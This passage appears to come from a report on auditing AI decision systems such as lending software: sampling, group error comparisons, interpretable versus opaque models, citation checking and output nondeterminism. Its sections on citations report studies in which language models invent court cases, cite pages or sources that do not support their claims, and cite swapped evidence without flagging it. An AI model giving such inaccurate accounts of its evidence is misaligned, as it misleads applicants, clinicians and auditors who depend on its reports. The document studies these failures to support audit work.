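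An auditor should ask whether the people who tuned the rules had already seen the test cases, because the choice of cases matters as much as the score. Al Ameen added 235 known facts to the companies' records in articles built from templates, and improved the software by studying which facts it missed. The software then recovered 188 of the 235. For a fairer test, Al Ameen froze the software and had a separate model write the same facts in new styles, such as podcasts and analysts' notes. The software recovered 38 of the 233 facts that an independent checker confirmed. It gave no wrong answers, mostly because it abstained.

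### Sampling the firings and the silence

Suppose the lender's debt rule fires on 400 of 10,000 applications. The auditor draws 100 of the 400 at random, checks each applicant's income and debts against payroll and credit bureau records, and finds that the policy required a refusal in 90. The rule's precision is about 90 per cent, but a different random 100 would have given a slightly different figure. A 95 per cent Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the precision across all 400:

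(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.90, *n* is 100, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The interval runs from about 83 to 94 per cent, so the rule has probably wrongly refused between 22 and 70 people. The interval is slightly too wide because the auditor has already checked a quarter of the firings. A correction for small populations, which Veskoukis and Kalles use to plan their sample, would narrow it by about 13 per cent. The Wilson formula also gives reasonable intervals when the observed share is near 0 or 100 per cent. If all 100 refusals had been right, it would give 96 to 100 per cent, while the simpler textbook formula would give 100 per cent with no uncertainty.

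None of this gives information about the 9,600 applications where the rule did not trigger. The rule may have missed no one it should have refused, or it may have missed thousands. It might have missed an applicant because a language model read too high an income from an employer's letter, or because the income field was blank. The auditor has to sample these applications too, and whoever checks them should not know what the software decided.

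Suppose the auditor checks 300 silent cases at random and finds 6 that the rule should have refused. That is 2 per cent, which suggests 192 missed cases among all 9,600 silent ones. The Wilson interval is 0.9 to 4.3 per cent, or 88 to 412 cases. Since the rule correctly caught about 360 applications, it caught roughly 65 per cent of those it should have, with a range of 47 to 80 per cent based on the interval for missed cases. A rule with 90 per cent precision can therefore miss half of the applications it should catch. Even if the auditor had found no misses among the 300, the true rate could be about 1 per cent, or 96 applications.

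The auditor can learn more from the same effort by checking a larger share of the cases where misses are likely. Suppose 600 of the silent cases have a blank income field or a ratio just under the limit. The auditor checks 150 of these and 150 of the other 9,000. Each checked case represents 4 applications in the smaller group and 60 in the larger one. If the auditor finds 12 misses in the smaller group and 1 in the larger, the estimated total is 12 × 4 + 1 × 60, or 108 misses. Treating the 300 checked cases as one random sample would give 416, nearly four times as many. More than half of the estimate of 108 comes from a single case, so it would be wise to check more of the larger group before relying on it.

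Veskoukis and Kalles likewise had a reviewer check both the records that the automated screen had rejected and those it had kept. The reviewer found that under 1 per cent of the rejected records were relevant. At a later stage, however, the automated check missed about 27 per cent of the papers that named a genuine input. They would not have found this by sampling only the accepted papers.

### Comparing errors between groups

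An overall error rate can hide a group that the rule treats much worse than others. The auditor should choose which rate to compare before seeing any results, because two reasonable choices can give opposite impressions. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, the rule refuses 100 in Group A and 400 in Group B, and 90 per cent of the refusals in each group are correct. The rule's precision is the same for both groups, but it has wrongly refused 10 people in A and 40 in B. If it also refused everyone it should have, 910 people in A and 640 in B met the policy. A qualified applicant therefore had a 1.1 per cent chance of being refused in A and 6.3 per cent in B.

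For most applicants the second comparison matters more, because it gives the risk to someone who has met the lender's conditions. To estimate it, the auditor needs qualified applicants from both groups, including those the lender approved. Say the auditor samples 200 qualified applicants from each group and finds 10 wrong refusals in A (5 per cent) and 24 in B (12 per cent). The 95 per cent interval for the difference is approximately

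*p*₂ − *p*₁ ± 1.96√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

which is 7 points, give or take 5.4. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With 100 people from each group and the same rates, the interval would run from about −1 to 15 points, and the auditor could not rule out equal treatment. If Group B makes up 5 per cent of applicants, a simple random sample of 400 would contain only about 20 of its members, so the auditor should draw a separate sample from each group. Lenders often hold no data on ethnicity, and then the auditor may have to use estimates or ask volunteers.

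Because the rules are explicit, the auditor can open the traces of the 24 wrong refusals and see which value was wrong in each. If most of them involve incomes read from letters about irregular work, the lender knows what to fix. A neural network could produce the same gap, but the auditor would have much less information about its cause.

### Whether to allow opaque models at all

An auditor can run all of these sampling tests on a neural network, because they require only the inputs, the network's answers and the correct answers. It is fair to ask why a model that passes them must also be readable.

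Rudin suggests a rule for certain high-stakes decisions: nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would let organisations use the black box but make them report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The main example is COMPAS, the American arrest-risk score, which needs more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS, trained on data from Florida, produced a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its rates of correct and incorrect predictions are similar to those of COMPAS. CORELS finds such lists by minimising

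share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, an extra rule has to cut errors by at least one percentage point to be worth including.

A short list of factors leaves less room for typing errors. If clerks have a 1 per cent chance of mistyping each of 130 factors, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error. Omissions are also easier to spot. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this, whereas anyone who reads the three rules can see what they leave out. Readers can also see that the first rule treats young men differently from young women, and argue about whether a court should accept that.

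Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take more computation and expertise to build, and that a ban applied too broadly could discourage companies from working on useful systems. But readable models can become more accurate, because people can see what is wrong with them. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data.

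The opposing camp would judge a model by its results. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) calls this the "Validation View", which holds that clinicians may rely on an opaque system once it has met the standards used for drugs and devices. Holm attributes it to Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues, who want "thorough and rigorous validation" across varied populations, including checks that marginalised groups do not lose out. They and the philosopher Alex John London point out that medicine already relies on black boxes such as lithium, which psychiatrists have prescribed for decades without fully understanding how it works. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for most of a century because of a theory about how breast cancer spreads, until trials showed that less drastic surgery worked as well. On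 this view, choosing a readable but less accurate model means missing diseases that doctors could have treated.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues make a narrower argument against the separate explanations that developers attach to a black box afterwards, which they say give users "ersatz understanding". Changing a few pixels of a scan can produce a very different explanation, and an approximate explanation can mislead people investigating a mistake. They want regulators to put more weight on clinical trials that test how a device performs with its intended users.

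Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses predicted kidney damage to decide which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines. They would use an interpretable model there even if it were somewhat less accurate, because fairness requires clear procedures set in advance. This goes further than Rudin's proposed ban on opaque models, which applies only when an interpretable model performs equally well. The two sides mostly disagree about tasks such as reading scans, where interpretable models may not match the best opaque ones.

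The drug comparison has a weakness, because a tablet is the same in every hospital but a model can depend on details that differ between hospitals. Rudin cites a neural network that picked up the word "portable" on X-ray images, which identified the type of equipment and had no direct bearing on the patient's condition. Such a network could pass a test at the hospital where it was developed and fail elsewhere. Testing at a second hospital would probably reveal the drop in accuracy, which is why Ghassemi and colleagues ask for varied populations. But many devices have not had such testing. Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the American market by a route that usually requires no clinical trial.

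Holm adds that good average results may not be enough for a decision that doctor and patient make together. In an example Holm takes from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor knows the system is accurate but cannot tell her why it ranks this above other treatments. Holm accepts that validated accuracy may be enough for some other decisions.

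It is less clear that an explanation added afterwards would help her. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve clinicians' working understanding and the accuracy of clinicians and AI together. Holm compares them to the ideal gas law, which simplifies how real gases behave but still helps people understand them. The comparison works only if someone has tested the explanation as thoroughly as physicists have tested the gas law, and Holm agrees that this is the real challenge.

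Critics of Rudin can also point out that reading a model does not explain why its patterns hold. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated 20,000 hospital patients and trained a model to predict kidney disease. In their data, smoking and age raised the risk and insulin had no effect. The model predicted well, but it ranked insulin as the most important factor and smoking as the least, and it predicted a lower risk for older patients. Each pattern was real in the data. Insulin was a sign of diabetes, which was not among the model's inputs, and high blood pressure already provided the information about smoking. Older patients had more of the other conditions that put people in hospital.

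The simulation used a complex model, but Carriero and colleagues argue that the same holds for fully transparent models. A clinician who read "older means safer" might reject an accurate rule, and one who treated the insulin finding as advice could do serious harm. An odd-looking rule gives the auditor a reason to check outcomes where the organisation uses the rule, since the age pattern would probably not hold outside a hospital.

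None of these objections refutes Rudin's weaker proposal. It would require one more measurement, and people who care about validated results have little reason to refuse it.

### What readable rules cost in accuracy

Language models have made it easier to produce good rules. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) describes CLIPPER, a system in which a coding model writes one rule at a time. The model receives up to 100 labelled examples, drawn mostly from cases that the existing rules handle badly, and writes a short test in Python. Ordinary software scores the test on all the training data, keeps or rejects it, and draws new examples. The finished rules run without a language model, so an auditor can trace them like hand-written ones.

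Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with SLIPPER, a rule-learning algorithm from 1999, on seven tables of data, including ones on credit risk and rearrest. With 1,200 training cases and samples of 100 for both, CLIPPER was wrong 22.5 per cent of the time and SLIPPER 23.4 per cent. When SLIPPER could search all the data, it matched CLIPPER, and with 2,000 cases it beat every version of CLIPPER. The gap was much larger for text. With 750 training examples and the same word lists, CLIPPER's error rate was 16.4 per cent and SLIPPER's was 26.0 per cent. CLIPPER's rule sets were short, with medians between 4.5 and 13.5 rules.

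The coding model's background knowledge accounts for some of this. When the researchers replaced the names of columns and categories with meaningless labels, the average error on tables rose from 22.7 to 23.8 per cent. Such knowledge could include stereotypes as well as medical or financial facts, so learned rules need the same checks for proxies and group errors as any others. The researchers warn that accuracy on benchmarks does not make the rules suitable for decisions about individuals, and an error rate above 20 per cent would be hard to defend in lending. The researchers mainly compare their method with other interpretable ones, so the results do not show what a lender would lose by giving up a black-box model.

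Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, come closer to that comparison. They asked a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to predict from credit reports which borrowers were at risk of default. It was right 50.7 per cent of the time on a test set split evenly between the two classes, about the same as random guessing. In a second design, the same model proposed ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a borrower was using more than 40 per cent of their revolving credit. The model judged each feature for each borrower, and a simple weighted formula combined the answers. The researchers then gave the model the formula's mistakes and let it revise the features over 15 rounds. The final version was right 69.0 per cent of the time.

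The overall accuracy of 50.7 per cent did not show how the model had failed. It had labelled 81 per cent of the borrowers "at risk", so it caught most of the risky ones but wrongly flagged most of the safe ones. A lender that saw only the overall accuracy might have concluded that the task was hard. The results for each class made the bias obvious, and a lender that knows the outcomes can calculate these results for an opaque model too.

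Readable features lowered accuracy on another task, sorting news stories into four topics. The model alone was right 89.7 per cent of the time, compared with 81.3 per cent for the revised features. On a third task, classifying emotions in online comments, the features were slightly more accurate than the model alone, at 41.0 per cent against 38.7 per cent. Features seem to help most when the model performs poorly on the subject or the category names are a bad guide to the right answer.

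The credit result needs some caution. Each test used about 100 borrowers, and for a result of 69 per cent on 100 cases, the Wilson interval is 59 to 77 per cent. Butler and colleagues tested only one small model, and a stronger one might have done much better by itself. They also did not train a conventional black box, such as a neural network, on the same credit data. The formula depends on facts read by the model, but a lender could avoid that here because the final features are numerical cut-offs that a database query can check exactly.

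These results do not support the idea that readable rules must be less accurate on credit data, but they do not show how much accuracy a particular lender would lose by using them. The lender can find out by running its best rule list and its best opaque model on the same held-out applications and reporting both error rates for each group, with intervals. If it has tested only 100 applications and the intervals overlap widely, it has not shown that it needs the opaque model.

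## Checking the cited evidence

A lender can apply a sound rule and still refuse Alex wrongly if the evidence is bad. Suppose the case file gives Alex's income as $5,000 a month and cites the employer's letter. The lender may have no such letter, or the letter may give a different figure. The letter may have been out of date when the lender relied on it, or someone may have deleted it since. Alex may also have sent a payslip showing a higher income, which the software never opened. An auditor can check for these failures in roughly that order.

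Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, propose a specification for the record that an AI system should keep with each answer. They point out that a cited source does not necessarily support the claim, and that an unaltered record can still describe a wrong answer. Both authors belong to the organisation that develops the software they tested, and much of their evaluation is only proposed. They have not yet had people judge whether the evidence supports the software's claims, or tested whether anyone can recover that evidence later. They also report several of the software's failures, which are easier to trust than its reported successes.

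### Does the source exist?

Invented court cases are the best-known citation failure. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 of the cases the models cited. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference number belonged to different cases. The hallucination rate fell from around 25 per cent for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23 per cent for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1, but the problem continues. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026.

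The result of looking up a citation depends on the database. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, put 100 questions about Ukrainian law to four models and checked the statutes they cited against references collected from court decisions. With an early, sparse version of the collection, 15 to 21 per cent of the citations appeared to be invented. With a version built ten weeks later, which had about 700 times as many records, the figure for the same answers was 0.1 to 1.1 per cent. All 54 citations that the sparse version had flagged were to real articles of law. Even the larger version could not distinguish an invented article from a repealed one, or from a real one that no court had cited. An auditor should therefore treat a missing entry as a reason to consult the official source, not as proof of fabrication.

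Some citation scores test only whether a source exists, although their names suggest more. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *Policy-as-Skill*, tested thirteen methods on 600 questions about organisational policies. A conventional system, in which a language model answers from retrieved documents, had a "citation precision" of 0.994 but reached the right decision only 49.8 per cent of the time. A plain keyword search scored 1.000 for citations and 28.5 per cent for decisions. Citation scores can be high even when many decisions are wrong because the paper's measure checks only whether each citation refers to something the system had retrieved. Other researchers use "citation precision" for tests of whether a source supports a claim, so an auditor has to read the definition behind any such score.

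*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, the money-laundering study, uses the clearer name "citation validity" for the share of cited evidence identifiers that exist in the material given to the model. On synthetic bank data, the full system scored 0.98, while a model without retrieval scored 0.62. A lender could automate this check for every case, but a score of 0.98 would not show that any letter supported the income figure it was cited for.

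### The right document and the wrong page

A citation can name a real document but point to the wrong place in it. In a long credit report, this could send the auditor to the debts of someone with a similar name. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested whether language models detect such errors in law. Verma took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and either substituted an unrelated case or changed only the page number. Fourteen model configurations then assessed whether the cited text supported the claim. They detected 93 to 100 per cent of the citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they detected 37 to 61 per cent in court opinions and 52 to 83 per cent in briefs. The models that missed the error tended to accept a page because it discussed the same topic.

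Catching more errors usually meant more false alarms. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught 61 per cent of the wrong pages but flagged 35 per cent of the correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37 per cent of the wrong pages and flagged 4 per cent of the correct citations.

Giving a model search tools does not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and asked GPT-5 to find them using legal databases. It found 95.2 per cent of the altered quotations but only 52.8 per cent of the wrong page numbers, partly because page numbers were hard to obtain without a commercial subscription. Overall, it found 84.4 per cent of the planted errors, with an F1 score of 55.0 per cent. These figures imply that about 41 per cent of its warnings matched a planted error, although a few of the others identified real mistakes in the original briefs. An auditor could use such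 a tool to decide which citations to check first, but could not rely on it to clear the rest.

### Support for the whole claim

If the passage is at the cited location, the auditor asks whether it gives good reason to believe every part of the claim. The file might state that Alex earns $5,000 a month in a permanent job but quote a sentence that gives only the salary. The quotation is accurate, but it doesn't show that the job is permanent.

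This kind of partial support is common in medical answers. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave fourteen models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, along with sections from four clinical guidelines, and required an exact quotation for every clinical claim. Claude Opus 5 attached one to 98.0 per cent of its claims, but its quotations fully supported only 37.1 per cent of them. The best models fully supported 72 to 78 per cent of theirs. A language model judged the support, and the researchers compared its reliability with people's.

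Many of the details that the quotations did not support had support in the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read. The researchers searched those sections, and counting the text they found raised the model's share of fully supported claims to 85.1 per cent. A clinician with only the quotations could not have known that this support existed.

Support is also weak in reports that models write after searching the web. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models in *Cited but Not Verified*. At least 94 per cent of the leading models' links worked and more than 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported the cited facts only 39 to 77 per cent of the time. More searching made this worse. When the researchers raised the limit on tool uses, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from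 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers counted uncertain cases as failures, so some of the failed claims may have been true.

*Commit or Abstain?* cites a preregistered evaluation of commercial legal research tools in which systems that retrieve documents hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of queries. Some of the developers had marketed their tools as free of hallucinations.

Organisations with many cases may want software to measure how well evidence supports a claim, but simple methods can be badly wrong. Ozturk and Aydiner's software scored how many words a claim shared with its evidence. Among the test claims, those the evidence contradicted scored higher on average (0.890) than those it supported (0.780), because changing one number or adding "not" leaves nearly all the words the same. The developers then built a detector that compares numbers, dates, names and negations.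 It caught 52 of 59 contradicted claims in a constructed test, but on real answers from the software, it caught only 33 of 59 invented answers and wrongly flagged 46 of 137 good ones.

The money-laundering study's "evidence support" score, 0.88 for the full system, has a similar weakness. It counts a sentence as supported if the cited evidence contains the names and numbers in that sentence. If a letter states that Alex's pay fell from $6,000 to $5,000, a sentence citing the letter would pass even if it claimed that Alex's pay rose from $5,000 to $6,000. The study also measures whether the main reasons for a decision each cite both a policy and a fact about the customer. This is closer to what an auditor needs, since a refusal has to rest on both.

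Ozturk and Aydiner's proposed measure relies on human judges instead. They would mark each important claim as fully supported, partly supported, unsupported or impossible to assess, and would count separately the claims with no evidence attached. The main score is

fully supported claims / all important claims

Suppose a set of refusals contains 20 claims. The auditor can open the evidence for 12 of them, and that evidence fully supports 9 claims. The score is 9 out of 20, or 45 per cent. Dividing by 12 instead would give 75 per cent, and a lender could raise that to 100 per cent by losing the evidence for the three claims it did not fully support. Dividing by all 20 claims removes this incentive.

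### Evidence from the wrong case

A reviewer may miss irrelevant evidence if the conclusion looks right. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* tested this by having a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write audit reports on 60 policy passages. Qwen also received evidence about the internal workings of another model that had processed the same passage. In one version, the researchers secretly replaced this evidence with evidence from a different case.

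Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. In 39 of the 60 cases with swapped evidence, they gave the report at least 4 for both correctness and misuse of evidence. The model could work out the right answer from the passage and then cite irrelevant material. Only 3 of those 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak. Reports averaged 9.65 citations with the wrong evidence and 10.13 with the right evidence, so the number of citations didn't help identify reports with the wrong evidence.

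The result comes from one small model, and a stronger one might detect the swap more often. An auditor can check the lender's own system by running the same test on it. If the auditor replaces Alex's bank statements with Beth's and the system cites them without flagging the mismatch, its citations are poor evidence that it reads the documents.

### Valid on the date that matters

A passage may support a claim but come from a document that no longer applied or did not yet apply. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that outdated documents caused models to give wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly without documents. The old documents were genuine and relevant, so a search by topic would still find them. Using dates in the search reduced the problem, provided the dates were reliable.

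The newest version of a source is not always the right one to use. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) gives the example of a doctor accused of negligence. A court has to judge the doctor by the medical knowledge available at the time of treatment, which may differ from what is known by the time of the trial. The system in the money-laundering study gives priority to the latest policy in force, which makes sense for a new alert but not for reviewing an alert from last year. The record should therefore show the period in which each source applied and the date the software retrieved it.

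The source must also be an authority on the claim it supports. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' test documents include a simplified summary of the EU AI Act written for teaching. A system could quote this summary perfectly and still have no legal basis for its answer. Software can check a document's type and author against a list of approved sources, but a person has to decide which sources belong on the list.

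### Recovering the evidence later

By the time of an audit, the lender may have updated its software or replaced its documents. Ovcharov could not rerun the original test of legal citations because routine maintenance had overwritten the sparse database within ten weeks. A lender that stores only a link to "the current credit policy" will likewise lose its evidence when that policy is replaced.

Ozturk and Aydiner propose separate tests for two kinds of recovery. "Restoration" means retrieving the exact documents attached to an answer and confirming that their versions and digital fingerprints match the record. "Re-derivation" means rerunning the original search with the same settings and collection, and getting the same set of documents. The success rate for each test is the number of successes divided by all the cases selected, including any that nobody could assess. They would measure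 both rates immediately after the answer and again after an update, but they have not yet done so. An auditor could start with restoration by choosing 50 refusals from before the lender's last update and asking for the documents behind each one.

A digital signature can help show that nobody has changed a record since the software signed it, but not that the answer was right. If Alex's letter is a forgery and the software correctly copies $5,000 from it, the signed record will pass every integrity check. The signature also does not show that the organisation recorded every case or kept every document that mattered.

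Integrity checks can also fail when the signature is genuine. When Ozturk and Aydiner examined a record from their software in real use, the signature passed, but three other checks failed, including the one for the record's content, and two gave no result. They also found no mismatches between 7,230 stored passages and their digital fingerprints. However, the software had calculated those fingerprints from the text it held at the time, so the match could not reveal changes made before then.

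### What the system left out

These checks all start from a cited document, so they cannot reveal a relevant document that the system never cited. Suppose Alex's file contains the employer's letter and a more recent payslip for $6,000. The refusal cites the letter, which is genuine, supports the figure of $5,000 and is in storage. The lender could score 100 per cent on every check and still have refused Alex on the wrong income.

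Documents can disappear at several points. The software may never search where the payslip is, may search there but fail to recognise it, or may find it and then drop it. In one of Ozturk and Aydiner's experiments, the software selected text containing the right answer for 221 questions, but for 118 of them that text was gone after the software cut the material to fit the model's input limit. A record listing only the documents the software had selected would not have shown this loss. A repaired version kept the text in all 221 cases, though the researchers did not show that the answers improved.

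A model may also use a source without citing it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that 30 to 46 per cent of claims were supported by the citation next to them. Other claims were supported by pages cited elsewhere in the answer, and some only by search results that the answer never cited. The auditor should therefore ask for the full search log, including the queries, the places searched, the results and anything the software discarded. The log can show that the software retrieved the payslip but did not use it. If the software never retrieved the payslip, the auditor has to look for it independently.

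Researchers can measure omission directly when they already know what a search should find. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) started with 102 articles, identified in an earlier manual review, that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. They asked five AI tools to find as many of these articles as possible. The best tool found 42, and all five together found 57. The other 45 were not named in any tool's output, though one tool's output also counted 19 further articles without naming them, and some of those may have been among the 102.

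Access explained much of the gap. With a university library login, one tool went from 42 articles to 82 and another from 15 to 79. Some older articles were available only as scanned images that the tools could not search. One publisher's website allowed one tool and blocked another. The choice of database also mattered. Google Scholar searches the full text of articles and returned 183 results for the phrase, while Web of Science searches only titles, abstracts and keywords and returned 11. The tools' lists of articles did not show how much was missing.

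### Estimating how much is missing

An auditor rarely has a complete list like this but can estimate the number of missing documents by running a second, independent search. Suppose the system cites 12 relevant documents, the auditor's search finds 15, and 9 are on both lists. The system found 9 of the auditor's 15, or 60 per cent. If the auditor's documents are typical of all the relevant ones, the system probably found about 60 per cent of the total as well. The estimated total is therefore

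12 × 15 / 9 = 20

The two lists contain 18 different documents, so by this estimate about two more have not been found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing animals, then counting the marked ones in a second catch.

The numbers are small, so the estimate is rough. If the lists had shared 7 documents, the estimated total would have been about 26 and the system's coverage 47 per cent. With 11 shared documents, the estimated total would have been about 16 and the coverage 73 per cent.

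The method assumes that a document found in one search is neither more nor less likely to turn up in the other. This is often false, because some documents are easier to find than others. If both searches use the same database, keywords or language model, they will tend to find and miss the same documents. The overlap will then be too large, and the system will appear to have missed fewer documents than it did.

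The Spanish plume results show how large this error can be. The two most successful tools, Codex and ChatGPT Deep Research, found 42 and 40 of the articles. All five tools together found only 57, so these two must have shared at least 25. The formula would then give a total of no more than 42 × 40 / 25, or about 67, when the true number was 102. An auditor would have concluded that Codex had found at least 63 per cent of the articles, but it had found 41 per cent. Both tools ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and an article that neither could open or search was missing from both lists.

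Even separate searches designed by experts can miss the same relevant papers. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of research on specialised models, tested its own search of two databases against papers already known to be relevant. The search missed about one in seven. Many of these were older papers whose abstracts lacked the field's current terms, and a second search using the same terms would probably have missed them too.

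The opposite error can occur if the auditor deliberately searches where the system did not. The overlap will then be too small, and the formula will underestimate the system's coverage. The two searches must also cover the same period and apply the same test of relevance. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes software that found five of the seven studies in a published review and added three others. One of the three was published after the review's search ended, so the review had not missed it.

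Part of the result holds without the independence assumption. In the example with 12 and 15 documents, the auditor has seen 18 relevant documents and the system cited 12 of them, so its coverage is at most 67 per cent, however many documents remain unfound. The auditor can make the estimate more trustworthy by varying the search method as well as the search terms, for instance by having a person read the lender's incoming post for a sample of applicants. The auditor should also read the documents the system did not cite, because one payslip that reverses a refusal matters more than five duplicates of the letter.

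### What a rule can require

An explicit evidence rule can state in advance how much evidence is enough. The lender might require two consecutive payslips and a credit report less than 30 days old before it refuses anyone because of their income. If Alex's file contains only the employer's letter, the rule produces no decision, and the trace lists the missing items. Without such a rule, a language model could write a convincing refusal from the letter alone, and the auditor would have no stated standard to check it against.

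A rule can also list the sources the software must search. The auditor can then check that it searched each one and that every search worked. It is easy to test whether the software checked the payroll service, the credit bureau and the applicant's uploads, but almost impossible to test whether it checked all relevant evidence. In *Policy-as-Skill*, each policy module lists the sources it may search and the evidence it requires. If that evidence is missing, the module sends the case for human review or returns "unknown".

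A system can meet requirements of this kind and still reach the wrong decision. With its evidence checks switched on, the Policy-as-Skill system had perfect citation precision but was right only 53.8 per cent of the time. The researchers then added rules that could overrule the model, and accuracy rose to 61.2 per cent. The rules corrected 181 wrong decisions but made 137 right ones wrong. They did best on conflicts between policies, where accuracy rose from 41 to 100 per cent and the correct response was always to send the case to a person. Accuracy in classifying risks fell from 71 to 47 per cent. The researchers had used earlier results from the same 600 cases to develop the system, so it may do worse on new ones. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues conclude that such rules suit clear requirements, such as what to do when mandatory evidence is missing, better than questions of interpretation.

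A relevance rule can be applied only to evidence the software searches for. If the lender lists only payslips, employers' letters and credit reports, the software will never find the rental income in Alex's tax return. The trace will still show a complete search, because the software checked everything on the lender's list. The auditor can find such gaps by asking a sample of refused applicants what else they could have sent.

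## Testing whether the stated reasons changed the answer

In its refusal letter, the lender tells Alex that monthly debts of $2,000 are too high for an income of $5,000. The debts are real and the credit policy sets such a limit, but the software may have refused Alex for another reason. An auditor can investigate with counterfactual tests, dividing the application into factors such as debt, income, credit score, employment history and address, then changing them one at a time and rerunning the application. The more often changing a factor reverses the answer, the more that factor matters.

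In the structured-data design, the auditor can predict every result from the rule and its trace. The debt limit should still count against Alex at $1,750 a month and stop doing so at $1,749. One run at each amount is enough because the rule always gives the same result for the same figures. The auditor can already read what the rule depends on, so a surprising result would point to a fault in the implementation, such as an outdated rule file or code that overrides the rule. In the generated-answer design, these tests are the auditor's main evidence of what the recommendation depends on.

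### How often the answer changes by itself

The auditor should start by submitting the unchanged application many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Its "temperature" setting controls how randomly it picks each piece of text. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely piece, which should produce the same text every time but often does not.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending the model Qwen3-235B the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. At temperature zero, the model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

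The cause was rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how many requests the server handles at once. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the difference can change which one the model picks. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical, although a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. A lender that runs its own model could use such software, but one that rents a model usually has no control over the software it runs on.

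The number and type of processors can also change the output, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The problem is worst in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that some of these models do not accept a temperature of zero.

Two answers can use different wording and still recommend the same decision. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), researchers repeated requests 50 times and found that the exact text varied about 1 to 7 per cent of the time. When a language model compared the meanings, more than 99 per cent of the outputs matched. The auditor should therefore compare the recommendations and ignore the phrasing.

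Decisions do vary, mostly in close cases. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small, older OpenAI models to choose the better of two good answers, repeating each comparison 50 times. The flip rate for a comparison is

1 − (number of runs giving the most common verdict / total number of runs)

The average flip rates were 13.3 and 13.9 per cent at temperature 1, and 2.8 and 7.9 per cent at temperature zero. Rates at temperature 1 varied widely between comparisons. Roughly three in ten comparisons never flipped, and a similar share had flip rates above 20 per cent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model that judges whether answers meet a criterion. About 3 per cent of its verdicts changed at least once in five passes, and in every such case the model had assigned "met" a probability between 40 and 60 per cent.

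Newer models also differ from one another. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models each graded a small set of Thai bar exam essays three times at temperature zero. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 0.998 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 0.877.

A published average is thus a poor guide to how consistent the answer is for one applicant, especially one near the limit. Suppose the lender's model refuses Alex's unchanged file in 18 of 20 runs, and in 15 of 20 after the auditor removes a six-month employment gap. The refusal rate has fallen by 15 percentage points, but a rough 95 per cent interval for the change runs from a rise of 8 points to a fall of 38, so the gap may have made no difference.

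### Measuring the influence of one factor

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, define the influence of factor *j* as

Δ*ⱼ* = P(*M*(*x* with factor *j* replaced) ≠ *M*(*x*))

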